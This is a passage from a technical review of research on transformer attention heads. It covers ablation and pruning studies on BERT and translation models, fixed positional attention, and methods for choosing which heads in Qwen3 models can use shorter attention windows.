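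The sentence test is also a rough test of distance. Guan and colleagues don't define "sentence", and work on BERT often uses the word for a whole segment, which here would be the question or the entire passage. If they meant segments, two words 100 tokens apart in the passage would count as in the same sentence. Even with ordinary sentences, the last word of one and the first word of the next are only a token or two apart.

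### One task and no random control

SQuAD tests whether a model can find a short answer in a passage, and other tasks may depend on different heads. For example, in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed the heads in current GPT-style models that attend most to the beginning-of-sequence token, without retraining. These heads are the closest equivalent of BERT's vertical heads. The table shows the results of removing an eighth of the heads.

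| Model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Multiple-choice average | 0.648 | 0.641 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Maths word problems | 0.392 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-4B | Multiple-choice average | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B | Maths word problems | 0.861 | 0.317 |

On multiple-choice questions, these heads look as dispensable as the vertical heads in BERT-large. But on maths word problems, where the model has to write out an answer, removing them cuts Gemma's accuracy by a third and Qwen's by almost two-thirds. If Sok and colleagues had tested only multiple-choice questions, as Guan and colleagues tested only SQuAD, they would have missed this drop.

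*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) objects more generally to calling such heads redundant. In the BLOOM models, it attributes the heads' concentrated attention on the first token to how the models encode position, and reports that repairing the heads recovers useful capacity. On this view, a head that a model can do without may be the result of a training fault rather than capacity the model never needed.

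The experiment on BERT-large also lacks a random control. Removing 102 heads at once is a drastic change, and part of the gap between 4.59% and 79.92% could come from where the heads are, since the diagonal heads are spread over nearly all layers while the dense heads are mainly in the early ones. Guan and colleagues could have removed several random sets of 102 heads with the same spread over layers as the diagonal heads. If accuracy stayed high, the collapse would clearly be due to the diagonal heads.

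A few heads could also account for most of the effect of removing a group. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a small set of "universal heads" in Llama and Qwen models, typically in the first two layers. Removing them harms performance across many tasks and often makes the model repeat itself or produce nonsense. One of these heads, in Llama 3.1 8B, attends overwhelmingly to the beginning-of-sequence token, so a head can look idle and still be essential. If BERT-large has a few such heads and they are diagonal, the other diagonal heads might matter very little.

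Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, fine-tuned BERT-base on several tasks, with five random seeds per task. They removed the individual heads with the lowest estimated importance for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. The surviving heads differed a lot between seeds, with agreement of only 0.15 to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In this setting, a head's importance was much less repeatable than the distance groups in BERT-large.

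They also used the hand-labelled maps from Kovaleva and colleagues to classify the heads that survived with every seed. There was almost no correlation between having a heterogeneous pattern and being one of these heads (0.015, or 0.025 when they weighted attention by the size of the vectors it carries). With the weighting, more of the surviving heads were classified as diagonal.

Prasanna and colleagues found that many of the important heads were diagonal, which agrees with the result for BERT-large. This seemed redundant to them, since one or two heads should be enough to find the neighbouring tokens. Guan and colleagues removed all 102 diagonal heads from BERT-large at once, so their ablations can't show how many of them the model needs. They also didn't let the model adapt after the removal, so we can't tell whether a model could learn to work without these heads.

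## Pruning heads and fixing their reach in advance

Removing a head from a trained model shows whether the model relies on it, but the model might have managed without that head if it had been made to adapt. Pruning studies remove heads permanently, and many then continue training so the rest of the model can adjust. Other studies fix where heads attend before training starts, which tests whether a local head needs any information besides position.

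Most of this work used translation models, in which an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder generates the translation from left to right. The decoder's cross-attention heads attend to the encoder's output. These studies usually measure translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. A difference of a few tenths of a point is small.

### Removing heads without retraining

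Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, first removed heads one at a time by setting their output to zero. In an English-to-French model with 96 encoder heads, only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly at the 1% level, and four of those improved it. (About one removal in 96 would pass that level by chance.)

They then removed every head except the best one, one layer at a time. In a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI, this caused no significant loss in any layer, and accuracy fell by at most 0.96 points. Most layers of the translation model also needed only one head, but cutting the decoder's last cross-attention layer to one head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points.

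To remove heads from all layers together, Michel and colleagues ranked them by

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| o_h(x) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial o_h(x)} \right|$$

where $o_h(x)$ is the head's output for input $x$ and $L$ is the loss. The dot product estimates how much the loss would change if the head's output shrank to zero. Taking the absolute value stops gains on some inputs from cancelling losses on others. They removed a tenth of the heads at each step, starting with the lowest scores. BERT's accuracy on MNLI held up until about 40% of its heads were gone, and then fell sharply. On three other tasks, BERT could lose 50% to 60%.

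BERT can do without 11 of the 12 heads in any one layer, but not in every layer at once, so other layers must be compensating for the missing heads. The effects of removing single heads were moderately consistent across MNLI's two test sets, which contain different kinds of text, with a correlation above 0.5. Michel and colleagues did not check where the heads attend, so their results don't show whether the dispensable heads were local.

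### Which heads survive pruning

Voita and colleagues did check. They multiplied the output of each of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model by a gate $g_h$, where 1 leaves the head alone and 0 removes it. Ideally, training would penalize the number of open gates, but that number changes in whole steps and so has no useful gradient. They therefore made each gate random during training, with a learned probability of being exactly zero, and penalized the expected number of open gates:

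$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{h} \left(1 - P(g_h = 0)\right)$$

Pruning keeps a head if closing its gate would raise the translation loss by more than roughly $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ removes more heads. Nearly all gates ended up fully open or fully closed. Voita and colleagues started from a trained model and kept the decoder fixed so that it couldn't compensate for the removed encoder heads.

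Pruning all but 10 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 BLEU. A model for film subtitles lost 0.25 BLEU with four heads left. The last heads pruned were mostly positional heads, which attend to an adjacent token, and syntactic heads. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had at least one head for every role the researchers had identified. An attribution method applied before pruning had also ranked positional heads among the most important.

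This is good evidence that local heads matter in translation encoders, and it agrees with the collapse Guan and colleagues saw when they removed BERT-large's diagonal heads. But a head can also be important without focusing on nearby words. In the first layer of every model, the attribution method ranked one head far above the rest, and that head attends to the rarest words in the sentence, wherever they are.

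As pruning removed heads, some of the remaining positional heads also began to track syntactic relations. This probably isn't only because syntactically related words are often close together, since Voita and colleagues call a head syntactic only if it is at least 10% more accurate than the best fixed offset. A head that remains after pruning may therefore do more than it did in the original model.

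### Pruning BERT at random

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, tested whether it matters which heads are pruned. They removed random heads from BERT-base, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs (passes through the training data). The table gives accuracy on MNLI and the average over four tasks, including MNLI. Each figure for a pruned model is the mean of three random draws.

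| Heads removed | MNLI (%) | Four-task average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 89.9 |
| 50% | 83.0 | 89.0 |
| 70% | 80.4 | 87.0 |
| 90% | 75.1 | 82.9 |

With retraining, BERT still classifies three-quarters of MNLI examples correctly after losing 90% of its heads, which leaves about 14. Always giving the most common answer would score about 35%. When Michel and colleagues pruned heads without retraining, accuracy fell sharply once more than 40% were gone, even though they removed the least important heads first. Retraining seems to matter more than choosing the right heads, at least until very few are left.

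Prasanna and colleagues found something similar when they pruned both heads and feed-forward blocks. After they fine-tuned the pruned models again, random selections mostly did as well as selections based on importance.

Budhraja and colleagues conclude that interpreting heads gives little guidance on which ones to prune. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they tested importance by a head's location in the model. For example, with 75% of a translation model's heads removed, keeping more heads in the layers that Voita and colleagues had found important gave 28.48 BLEU, and keeping more in the other layers gave 28.35. They did not sort heads by where the heads attend, so they did not test whether local heads are harder to replace.

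Random pruning is also a weak test of a role that several heads share. BERT-base has four heads that put more than half their attention on the previous token. Pruning half of the 144 heads at random removes all four in only 6% of draws. Pruning 90% removes all four in 66% of draws, and accuracy also falls most at that level. A more direct test would remove all of BERT's local heads, as Guan and colleagues did, and then retrain the model.

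In BERT, removing all the heads from middle layers did more damage than removing them from the same number of top and bottom layers in 14 of 16 comparisons. But the middle layers were also consecutive, and Budhraja and colleagues found signs that removing consecutive layers is harmful in itself.

### Why pruning and single-head ablation disagree

Suppose a model has two heads that both attend to the previous token. Removing either one does no harm, so ablating one head at a time would make both seem unimportant. Removing both might ruin the model. If training then continues, a third head could learn to attend to the previous token, and the first two would seem dispensable after pruning. All three results would be correct, because the tests measure whether the trained model needs each head, whether it needs at least one of the two, and whether it can learn to do without both.

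Clark and colleagues suggested that some of BERT's heads may have little to explain because pruning them has little effect. Redundancy makes this inference doubtful, because redundant heads can each have a clear role, as both do in this example. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found similar redundancy in a simplified mathematical model. When the model had to detect $F$ hidden features with $H$ heads, pruning could remove about $H - F$ heads, leaving one per feature.

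*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) similarly separates pruning studies by whether the remaining heads can adapt. If they stay fixed, a head's importance has little to do with whether its pattern is interpretable. If they can adapt, the surviving heads tend to be interpretable but may no longer match the original heads one to one. Retraining is therefore a better way to find out what a model needs, but a worse way to find out what a particular head was doing.

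The choice of heads does seem to matter when few remain. Voita et al. and Budhraja et al. both pruned English-to-Russian models with 144 heads in total, trained on 2.5 million sentence pairs. The table compares how much BLEU their models lost. The random column averages three ways of dividing the remaining heads between the encoder, the decoder and cross-attention.

| Heads left | Learned gates | Random pruning, then retraining | Trained from scratch with few heads |
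|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 58 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 36 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 26 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

With about half the heads left, the choice of pruning method makes little difference to the score. With 26 heads left, random pruning lowers the score more than twice as much as learned gates do. This comparison is rough because the two teams' full models had different scores, and part of the gates' advantage may come from closing gradually.

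The last column comes from Voita and colleagues, who trained new models with the same number of heads in each layer as their pruned ones. These new models did worse than the pruned ones, so spare heads appear to help a model learn useful roles during training. The spare heads may be needed only briefly. *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020) reports removing up to three-quarters of a Turkish-to-English model's heads early in training, with an average loss of 0.1 BLEU.

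### Replacing heads with fixed patterns

Pruning can show that a local head matters, but not whether it matters only because of its locality. To test this, researchers replace the head's learned attention with a pattern that depends only on position. If the model performs just as well, the head's function required no information about the words. A drop in performance suggests that choosing tokens by their content presumably helped.

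In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) fixed the attention patterns of seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer before training. Three of these heads attend only to the current, previous and next token respectively. The other four cover the earlier context, the later context, or the whole sentence with most weight near its start or its end.

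The weights in these four patterns grow with the cube of the position. For the sixth token, the earlier context is the first four tokens, which get weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64, so even this broader pattern puts most of its weight on the nearest token it covers. The table gives BLEU scores for models with six encoder and six decoder layers.

| Encoder heads per layer | English–German | German–English | English–Vietnamese | Vietnamese–English |
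|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 learned | 25.02 | 30.99 | 29.85 | 26.15 |
| 7 fixed, 1 learned | 24.63 | 30.61 | 31.05 | 29.16 |
| 8 fixed | 24.64 | 30.56 | 31.45 | 28.97 |
| 1 learned, no others | 23.87 | 30.17 | 28.67 | 25.03 |

Fixing seven heads caused a small loss for German that was not statistically significant. Fixed heads were clearly better for Vietnamese, which had only 133,000 training sentences to German's 2.9 million. They supply useful patterns that a model would struggle to learn from so little data.

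The last row shows that this test is not very sensitive. A model with one learned head per layer and no fixed heads scores only about one point below the full model, so the other seven heads had little to contribute.

You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, ran a more sensitive version. They replaced every self-attention head in both the encoder and the decoder with a fixed bell curve centred on the previous, current or next token. The central token gets a weight of 0.40, its neighbours 0.24 each, and the tokens two places away 0.05 each. They also trained a model with no self-attention at all, which makes it possible to calculate how much of the benefit the fixed pattern recovers:

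$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{fixed} - \text{removed}}{\text{learned} - \text{removed}}$$

For English to Romanian, the model's BLEU score was 33.0 with learned self-attention heads, 32.9 with fixed ones and 27.0 with none. Fixed attention to nearby tokens therefore recovered 98% of the gain from self-attention. Fixing the cross-attention heads as well lowered the score to 25.5. This makes sense, because the next source word to translate depends on what the words are and on how the two languages order them.

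Across eight datasets, fixing self-attention changed the BLEU score by between -1.2 and +0.4. The largest loss was on the largest dataset, 10.5 million English–French sentence pairs, so learned attention may help more when a model has enough text to learn it.

BLEU also fails to capture some errors. In English-to-German tests of subject–verb agreement, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.8% with fixed self-attention, and the gap grew with the distance between the subject and the verb. The fixed model was also worse at detecting when a translation had lost its negation. A head that could attend to a particular distant word would be useful in these cases.

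### What a successful replacement shows

Both teams fixed the heads before training, so the rest of the model could compensate. You et al. found evidence that it did. In a model with four encoder and four decoder layers, removing the feed-forward layers lowered BLEU by 1.8 points with learned heads and 3.2 with fixed ones. Both teams' results show that a translation model can learn to work with purely positional heads, but not that the learned heads in an ordinary model respond only to position.

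In the models that Raganato and colleagues trained, disabling the learned eighth head after training lowered BLEU by 0.58 for English to German and 0.78 for German to English. But models trained from the start with a fixed head in its place scored almost exactly the same as models with the learned head. The finished models therefore used the learned head, but they could have learned to translate about as well without it.

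Disabling the learned head also made the German-to-English model worse at translating ambiguous words. Accuracy on one test fell from 83.4% to 81.6%, and from 79.3% to 76.1% in a model with a one-layer decoder. Raganato and colleagues infer that the head specializes in meaning. That seems plausible, but they did not run this test on models with eight fixed heads, which might have learned another way to resolve the ambiguity.

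A failed replacement is ambiguous too, because the researcher may have picked the wrong positions. When You and colleagues centred all the heads in the lowest and highest layers on the previous token, the English-to-German model scored 27.4 BLEU, and 30.3 when those layers used a mixture of offsets. The fixed attention doesn't depend on the words in either version, so the 2.9-point difference comes from the choice of positions. Unless the researcher has tried the best available fixed patterns, a failure doesn't suggest that content matters.

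Applying these results to BERT is also risky because BERT has no decoder. In another version, each fixed head copied one neighbouring token, so information could travel at most five tokens through the five-layer encoder. That model still scored 29.8, but its decoder could reach any source word through learned cross-attention. In BERT, all long-range information has to pass through self-attention.

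A better way to find out what a head does in a trained BERT model would be to replace its attention with a fixed pattern and leave everything else unchanged. If removing the head lowered accuracy on a task but fixing its attention on the previous token did not, position would account for the head's effect on that task. The share of the lost accuracy that the fixed pattern recovered would measure how much of the effect is due to position, and would test the head's function more directly than a locality score.

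### ModernBERT's local layers

ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT, limits how far most heads can attend, but not which tokens they attend to within that range. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) describes a base model with 22 layers of 12 heads and a maximum input of 8,192 tokens. Heads in every third layer can attend to the whole text. The others use a sliding window of 128 tokens, which presumably reaches about 64 tokens in each direction.

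That is a broad definition of local. Nearly all dependency relations span 18 tokens or fewer, so a head in a windowed layer could still follow almost any of them. In the 128-token passages Clark and colleagues used, the window would rule out only about a quarter of token pairs. ModernBERT is therefore evidence about heads' reach and doesn't suggest that they can ignore content.

Warner and colleagues compared this design with full attention in every layer and found identical performance on downstream tasks, even after training on 100 billion tokens, but they don't give the scores. The final models trained on 2 trillion tokens, mostly in texts of at most 1,024 tokens, so the comparison may not have tested very long inputs.

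ModernBERT's results on long documents are mixed. One test measured how well models retrieve relevant documents when each document is represented as a single vector. Without training on long documents, ModernBERT-base scored 27.4 out of 100, compared with 34.3 for GTE-en-MLM, a similar model. After such training, the scores were 44.0 and 44.4. Warner and colleagues mention local attention as a possible cause of the initial gap, but GTE-en-MLM also spent more of its training on long texts. When the models kept a separate vector for every token, ModernBERT scored 80.2 and GTE-en-MLM scored 69.3.

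There appears to be no published analysis of ModernBERT's individual heads. *Beyond Sequence Order* measured attention from verbs to their objects in this model but averaged it over all heads. A head-by-head analysis could show whether offset heads still form in the windowed layers, and whether heads in the unrestricted layers attend to more distant tokens than BERT's heads do.

ModernBERT also gives every head in a layer the same reach, which may not suit models trained without attention windows. *HydraHead* (2026) reports that single layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a GPT-style model, contain both heads that are critical for long texts and heads that are replaceable. Restricting a whole layer of that model after training would block some heads from distant tokens they rely on. ModernBERT was trained with windows from the start, so it could learn to handle long-range connections in its unrestricted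 layers.

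## Using locality scores to choose heads for a shorter attention window

Adding attention windows to a trained model takes much less compute than training a new one like ModernBERT, but someone has to choose which heads to limit. A locality score seems well suited to this choice, since a head that already attends mostly to nearby tokens should lose little. *BOSCH* reports tests of this idea on four current language models, using two scores that it traces to studies of BERT.

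### The trial

In a text of 32,768 tokens, a head with a window of 1,024 tokens needs only the latest 1,024 keys and values, or 1/32 of the full set. Heads that share keys and values have to switch to the window as a group. Giving half of the groups a window would cut storage for the text's keys and values by about 48%.

The four models, all from the Qwen3 family, have 1.7, 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. The smallest has 224 groups of heads, and the others have between 192 and 320. The researchers scored the heads on 64 needle-in-a-haystack texts of about 32,000 tokens and ranked the groups from local to distant. They then gave the most local groups a window, varying the share of groups from a quarter to seven-eighths, and tested the models without retraining them.

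DCAM (distance-conditioned attention mass) is window mass for 1,024 tokens, which *BOSCH* credits to Clark and colleagues. APL (answer-centric peak lag) is the peak-lag score, credited to Pascual and colleagues. A third score, FISHER, adapts a 2022 method for pruning networks. It starts with the gradient of the loss with respect to each attention weight and calculates

$$\Phi_{ij} = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}\,\alpha_{ij}\right)^2 \qquad\qquad s_{\text{FISHER}} = \frac{\sum_{i-j<W} \Phi_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \Phi_{ij}}$$

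Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives an estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight fell to zero. FISHER then sorts the squared estimates by distance and finds the share that falls inside the window, just as DCAM does with the weights themselves.

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a nearby token and 0.1 on a distant one. Its DCAM score is 0.90. If the gradient is 0.1 for the nearby token and 2 for the distant one, the squared products of attention and gradient are 0.0081 and 0.04, so the FISHER score is only 0.17. The head would be a likely candidate for a shorter window under DCAM but not under FISHER.

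The main test has six needle tasks, with texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In three of them the text contains one hidden fact, and in the other three the model has to pick the right fact from several similar ones. A perfect score is 100, and a score of about 12 means the model has lost its long-range recall. For example, when APL chose three-quarters of the 8B model's heads, the model found a single hidden fact in 32.3% of texts at 4,000 tokens, 15.6% at 8,000, 7.5% at 16,000 and 2.8% at 32,000. The rate falls by about half or more each time the length doubles, as we would expect if the model found only facts that were inside the window.

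| Heads with a window | Method | 1.7B | 8B | 14B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 92.7 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| A quarter | DCAM | 80.7 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 92.7 |
| A quarter | APL | 22.9 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 89.1 |
| A quarter | FISHER | 87.2 | 94.2 | 98.8 | 92.8 |
| A quarter | Direct search | 91.8 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Half | DCAM | 12.3 | 84.4 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| Half | APL | 13.5 | 67.6 | 91.3 | 50.1 |
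| Half | FISHER | 76.4 | 89.3 | 93.7 | 81.5 |
| Half | Direct search | 78.3 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 86.3 |
| Three-quarters | DCAM | 10.6 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 41.2 |
| Three-quarters | APL | 10.6 | 13.0 | 14.1 | 10.4 |
| Three-quarters | FISHER | 49.4 | 63.4 | 71.6 | 47.1 |
| Three-quarters | Direct search | 58.0 | 72.7 | 83.6 | 50.2 |

(These are the paper's overall averages. Its detailed table for the 1.7B model has some DCAM entries in the wrong places.)

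With windows on a quarter of the heads, DCAM nearly matches the original 8B and 14B models and beats FISHER on the 8B model. So these models have a good number of heads that rarely need distant tokens, and window mass can identify them. But this doesn't save much memory. The 8B model still ran out of memory on texts longer than 256,000 tokens, as the original did. With windows on three-quarters of its heads, it could handle a million tokens, but DCAM then does badly on every model.

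### What the comparison with FISHER shows

DCAM and FISHER use the same texts, window and grouping, and both rank the heads once, in the intact model. The large gap on the 1.7B model with half its heads limited, 12.3 for DCAM against 76.4 for FISHER, must therefore come from how the two scores weight attention. DCAM left half of the heads with full attention, but evidently too few of them were heads the model needs for recall.

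At that proportion, the gap is much smaller in the other models, at 4.9 points for 8B, 6.7 for 14B and 0.3 for 30B. At three-quarters, the gap is about 40 points in all but the largest model. Ranking heads by raw attention works tolerably well when many heads keep full attention, but poorly when only the few most important heads can keep it.

The gradient may not explain the whole gap, because FISHER also squares its terms. If a head puts half its attention on the previous token and spreads the other half evenly over 500 distant tokens, its DCAM score is 0.5. Its FISHER score would be 0.998 if the gradient were the same for every token, because squaring makes the 500 small weights almost disappear. *BOSCH* doesn't include a version that squares the attention weights without the gradient, which would separate the two effects.

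Attention sinks may also contribute. DCAM scores a head as distant if it puts most of its attention on the first token, so the head keeps its full attention even if it does little. This attention has little effect on the FISHER score if the first token's value vector is short. But giving such a head a short window is risky, because if the window excludes the first token, the head has to put that attention on other tokens.

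FISHER's advantage also depends on the test. It beats DCAM in 15 of 16 comparisons on the needle tasks, but only 9 of 16 on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks such as answering questions, summarizing and completing code. The researchers added maths word problems to this set. The contrast between tests is sharpest for APL on the 1.7B model with a quarter of the heads limited. APL scores 22.9 to FISHER's 87.2 on the needle tasks, but 36.8 to FISHER's 36.1 on LongBench.

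This makes sense because the researchers computed FISHER's gradients on needle texts, so the gradients estimate which attention matters for finding a hidden fact. Summarizing or working with code may rely on other heads. FISHER is better than DCAM at measuring what the model needs for one kind of task, but it isn't clearly better in general.

DCAM and APL tend to choose similar heads in the 8B and 14B models, and their choices differ from FISHER's. The agreement between DCAM and APL is evidence that the two locality formulas measure a common property, but the needle scores show that this property is a weak guide to which heads can be given a shorter attention window.

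### Entanglement

A more basic problem with ranking heads in the intact model is that a head's behaviour may change once other heads have windows. *BOSCH* calls this entanglement. Suppose a head in a low layer copies a fact from a distant token to a later one, and a head in a higher layer picks it up from there by attending to the previous token. The higher head looks local, and a window would not affect its own attention. But if the lower head gets a window, the higher head no longer receives the fact.

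Duplicate heads are also a problem, as in the pruning studies. A ranking gives each head a fixed place, so it can't account for cases where the model still works well with either of two heads limited to a shorter window, but not with both.

The alternative is to try out sets of heads and measure the damage. Trying every set is impossible, since there are more than $10^{66}$ ways to choose half of the 1.7B model's 224 groups. The paper's own method, also called BOSCH, therefore works in three stages:

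1. It goes through the layers from top to bottom, searching each one for the heads whose loss of reach lowers the needle score least. Heads it has already limited in higher layers stay limited.
2. It gives more windows to the layers that tolerated them well and fewer to the others, up to the overall proportion.
3. It searches again for the best heads, now in several layers at once.

The search takes up to 4 hours for the smallest model and 14 for the largest on eight GPUs, while the fixed rankings take less than an hour.

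Direct search did best in every needle test and every LongBench comparison. On the needle tasks, it beat FISHER by only 0.3 to 4.8 points with half the heads limited, and by 3.1 to 12.0 points with three-quarters limited. Entanglement can't explain most of DCAM's failures, because FISHER is also a fixed ranking and does far better. The search also optimized needle accuracy directly, so some of its lead may have nothing to do with entanglement.

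### Do the same heads stay local?

With a fixed ranking, every head that gets a shorter window when a quarter of the heads do also gets one when half do. The search starts afresh for each proportion, so it can leave out heads it chose for a smaller set. The table shows the share of heads in the smaller set that the search left out of the larger one. The last column shows the share we would expect if it picked both sets at random.

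| Change in proportion | Dropped, across the four models | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter to half | 26–30% | 50% |
| Half to three-quarters | 15–16% | 25% |
| Three-quarters to seven-eighths | 5–7% | 12.5% |

The choices overlap more than random sets would, but the turnover is substantial. *BOSCH* treats this turnover as a sign of entanglement, but it could also be noise in the search, which tries only a tiny fraction of the possible sets and scores them on 64 texts. Running the search twice at the same proportion would help to distinguish the two explanations. If a quarter of the heads changed between two such runs, the turnover would be weak evidence of entanglement.

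The researchers then took the heads that the search had chosen for the smaller set but not the larger one, and swapped them into the larger set in place of randomly chosen members. On the 1.7B model with half the heads limited, this replaced about 17 of 112 groups and lowered the needle score from 78.3 to 57.1. Across all models and proportions, the score fell by between 4.0 and 21.8 points.

This shows that a head can be a good choice in one set and a bad one in another, which is a problem for any single ranking of heads. But the experiment did not test other heads as a control. The search had already optimized the larger set, so almost any substitution would probably make it worse. A better test would also swap in heads that the search had chosen for neither set. If those did just as much damage, the effect would not be specific to the dropped heads.

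Retraining makes the choice of heads less important, as it did when Budhraja and colleagues pruned BERT. The researchers trained models with windows on three-quarters of their heads for another 2.5 billion tokens. With heads chosen using FISHER, needle scores rose from 47.1–71.6 to 94.1–99.8, almost level with direct search. On LongBench, direct search still scored clearly higher than FISHER in the 14B model, at 51.5 against 42.2. The researchers did not retrain any models with heads chosen using DCAM, so we don't know whether those would have recovered as well.

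### What follows for BERT

*BOSCH* concludes from the weak results of DCAM and APL that methods for studying BERT "do not transfer well to modern decoder-only architectures" (GPT-style models). This conclusion is broader than the trial supports.

BERT reads at most 512 tokens, so a 1,024-token window would cover its whole input. Every head in BERT would get the maximum DCAM score of 1 and an APL score of at least 0.5. The trial therefore doesn't use the distinction that matters in the BERT studies, between a head that attends to the next word and one that attends across the passage.

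The appendix of *BOSCH* describes both scores as adaptations, and the credited papers did not propose them. If anything, DCAM's failure agrees with Pascual and colleagues' finding that a deep head's attention map in BERT is a poor guide to which words influence its output.

The evidence is also narrow, because all four models are from one family and the test that separates the methods most clearly measures long-range recall. The random baseline picks whole layers rather than individual heads. With half the layers limited, it scored 38.0, 15.4, 39.2 and 16.0. DCAM did much better in three models and much worse in the smallest. A baseline of random heads would be more useful because it would show how much DCAM's ranking adds to spreading the windows over all layers.

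I read the trial as good evidence for a narrower claim, that window mass can identify some heads that can safely use a shorter window but is unreliable for deciding which heads the model needs for recall. DCAM may still correctly describe where each head attends.

### Scoring heads by what they retrieve

Another way to find the heads that need a long reach is to catch them using it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid short statements in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked about them. They counted a head as copying a token if its largest attention weight fell on that token in the hidden statement while the model was writing the same token. The retrieval score is

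$$s_{\text{retrieval}} = \frac{\text{number of the statement's tokens that the head copies}}{\text{number of tokens in the statement}}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token statement scores 0.9. The score depends only on whether the head attends to the right token at the right moment, not on how far back the statement is.

In each model, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero. Masking the top 50 heads brought every model's needle score below 50 out of 100, while masking 50 random heads lowered it much less. That control makes the causal evidence stronger than the evidence for most labels researchers have given BERT's heads. The scores are also fairly repeatable, with a correlation above 0.8 between a base model and versions of it with further training, such as chat models.

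Wu and colleagues also found that when a model failed to find the statement and invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text. A retrieval head can therefore attend to an attention sink much of the time, which would distort its average distance. The retrieval score avoids this problem because it uses only the steps where the model writes the answer.

*BOSCH* includes a related probe, called RAZOR, in its trial. The probe repeats a block of random tokens four times and measures how much each head attends to the earlier copy of the current token, or to the token after it, as an induction head does. (The printed formula for the second measurement points to the token *before* the earlier copy, which is presumably a mistake.) With three-quarters of the heads limited, the needle scores were:

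| Method | 1.7B | 8B | 14B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCAM | 10.6 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 41.2 |
| RAZOR | 47.8 | 64.9 | 71.3 | 37.2 |
| FISHER | 49.4 | 63.4 | 71.6 | 47.1 |

RAZOR uses only attention maps, not gradients, and almost matches FISHER on three of the models, so attention weights contain much of the information needed to choose the heads. DCAM loses that information by keeping only the distance and averaging over all tokens.

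*HydraHead* chooses heads with causal tests such as activation patching, which replaces one head's output with that head's output from an altered text that has a different answer, and measures how much the model's preference for the correct answer falls. The chosen heads kept full attention. The others got linear attention, which compresses the whole text into a memory of fixed size, and the model was trained further. With full attention in one-eighth of its heads, the model performed about as well on long texts as one with full attention in a quarter of its layers. This result supports choosing heads by function, but it doesn't show which heads would work with a shorter attention window.

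The same question arises for whole layers. In *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) limited every layer of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to a 2,048-token attention window while the model processed the prompt. They then restored full attention to one layer at a time and measured how much better the model predicted the correct answer. Because the other layers still had limited windows, this test accounts for some of the interactions between layers that a ranking in the intact model would miss.

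They kept full attention in the best 9 of 36 layers and tested the model on questions about long chat histories:

| Layers with full attention | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All 36 | 73.0 |
| 9, chosen by effect on the answer | 64.6 |
| 9, evenly spaced | 54.2 |
| 9, chosen by an attention-pattern rule | 38.2 |

Choosing layers by the attention-pattern rule worked less well than choosing them without regard to their behaviour. This is consistent with DCAM's failures, but the result comes from one model and one benchmark, and the rule was not run with its preferred settings. A further caveat is that an automated research system designed and ran the study and wrote most of the paper.

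Tang and colleagues ranked the layers again using 1,500-token prompts and found little correlation with the original ranking (0.31). This is weaker evidence than they suggest that their method detects a need for long-range attention, because a 2,048-token window covers the whole prompt. Full and windowed attention should therefore give the same result, so the second ranking is probably little more than rounding error, and a low correlation with it was to be expected.

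### Equal attention, opposite effects

The retrieval score works when the answer is copied from the text, but often it isn't. If a text mentions that Yuki lives near a museum, and the question is who has been to the museum's city, a head might attend to the museum's name and help the model write "Yuki". The retrieval score does not count this contribution because the attended token differs from the written one.

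Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, proposed a score called LOCOS for such cases. A model scores each candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of its final vector with a vector for that candidate. If $u_y$ is the vector for the correct answer and $f(x_j)$ is the transformed value vector from the work of Kobayashi and colleagues, then position $j$ contributes

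$$\phi_{tj} = \alpha_{tj}\; f(x_j) \cdot u_y$$

to the answer's score when the model writes token $t$. Norm weighting uses the length of $f(x_j)$, whereas LOCOS uses how far it points towards the correct answer.

Suppose two heads each put 0.4 of their attention on the hidden fact. The dot product is 5 in the first head, so that head raises the answer's score by 2, and -5 in the second, so that head lowers it by 2. If the rest of their attention is also the same, any measure that uses only attention weights, such as DCAM, mean distance or entropy, gives both heads the same value. This follows from the formula, and Gema and colleagues did not look for such a pair in a real model.

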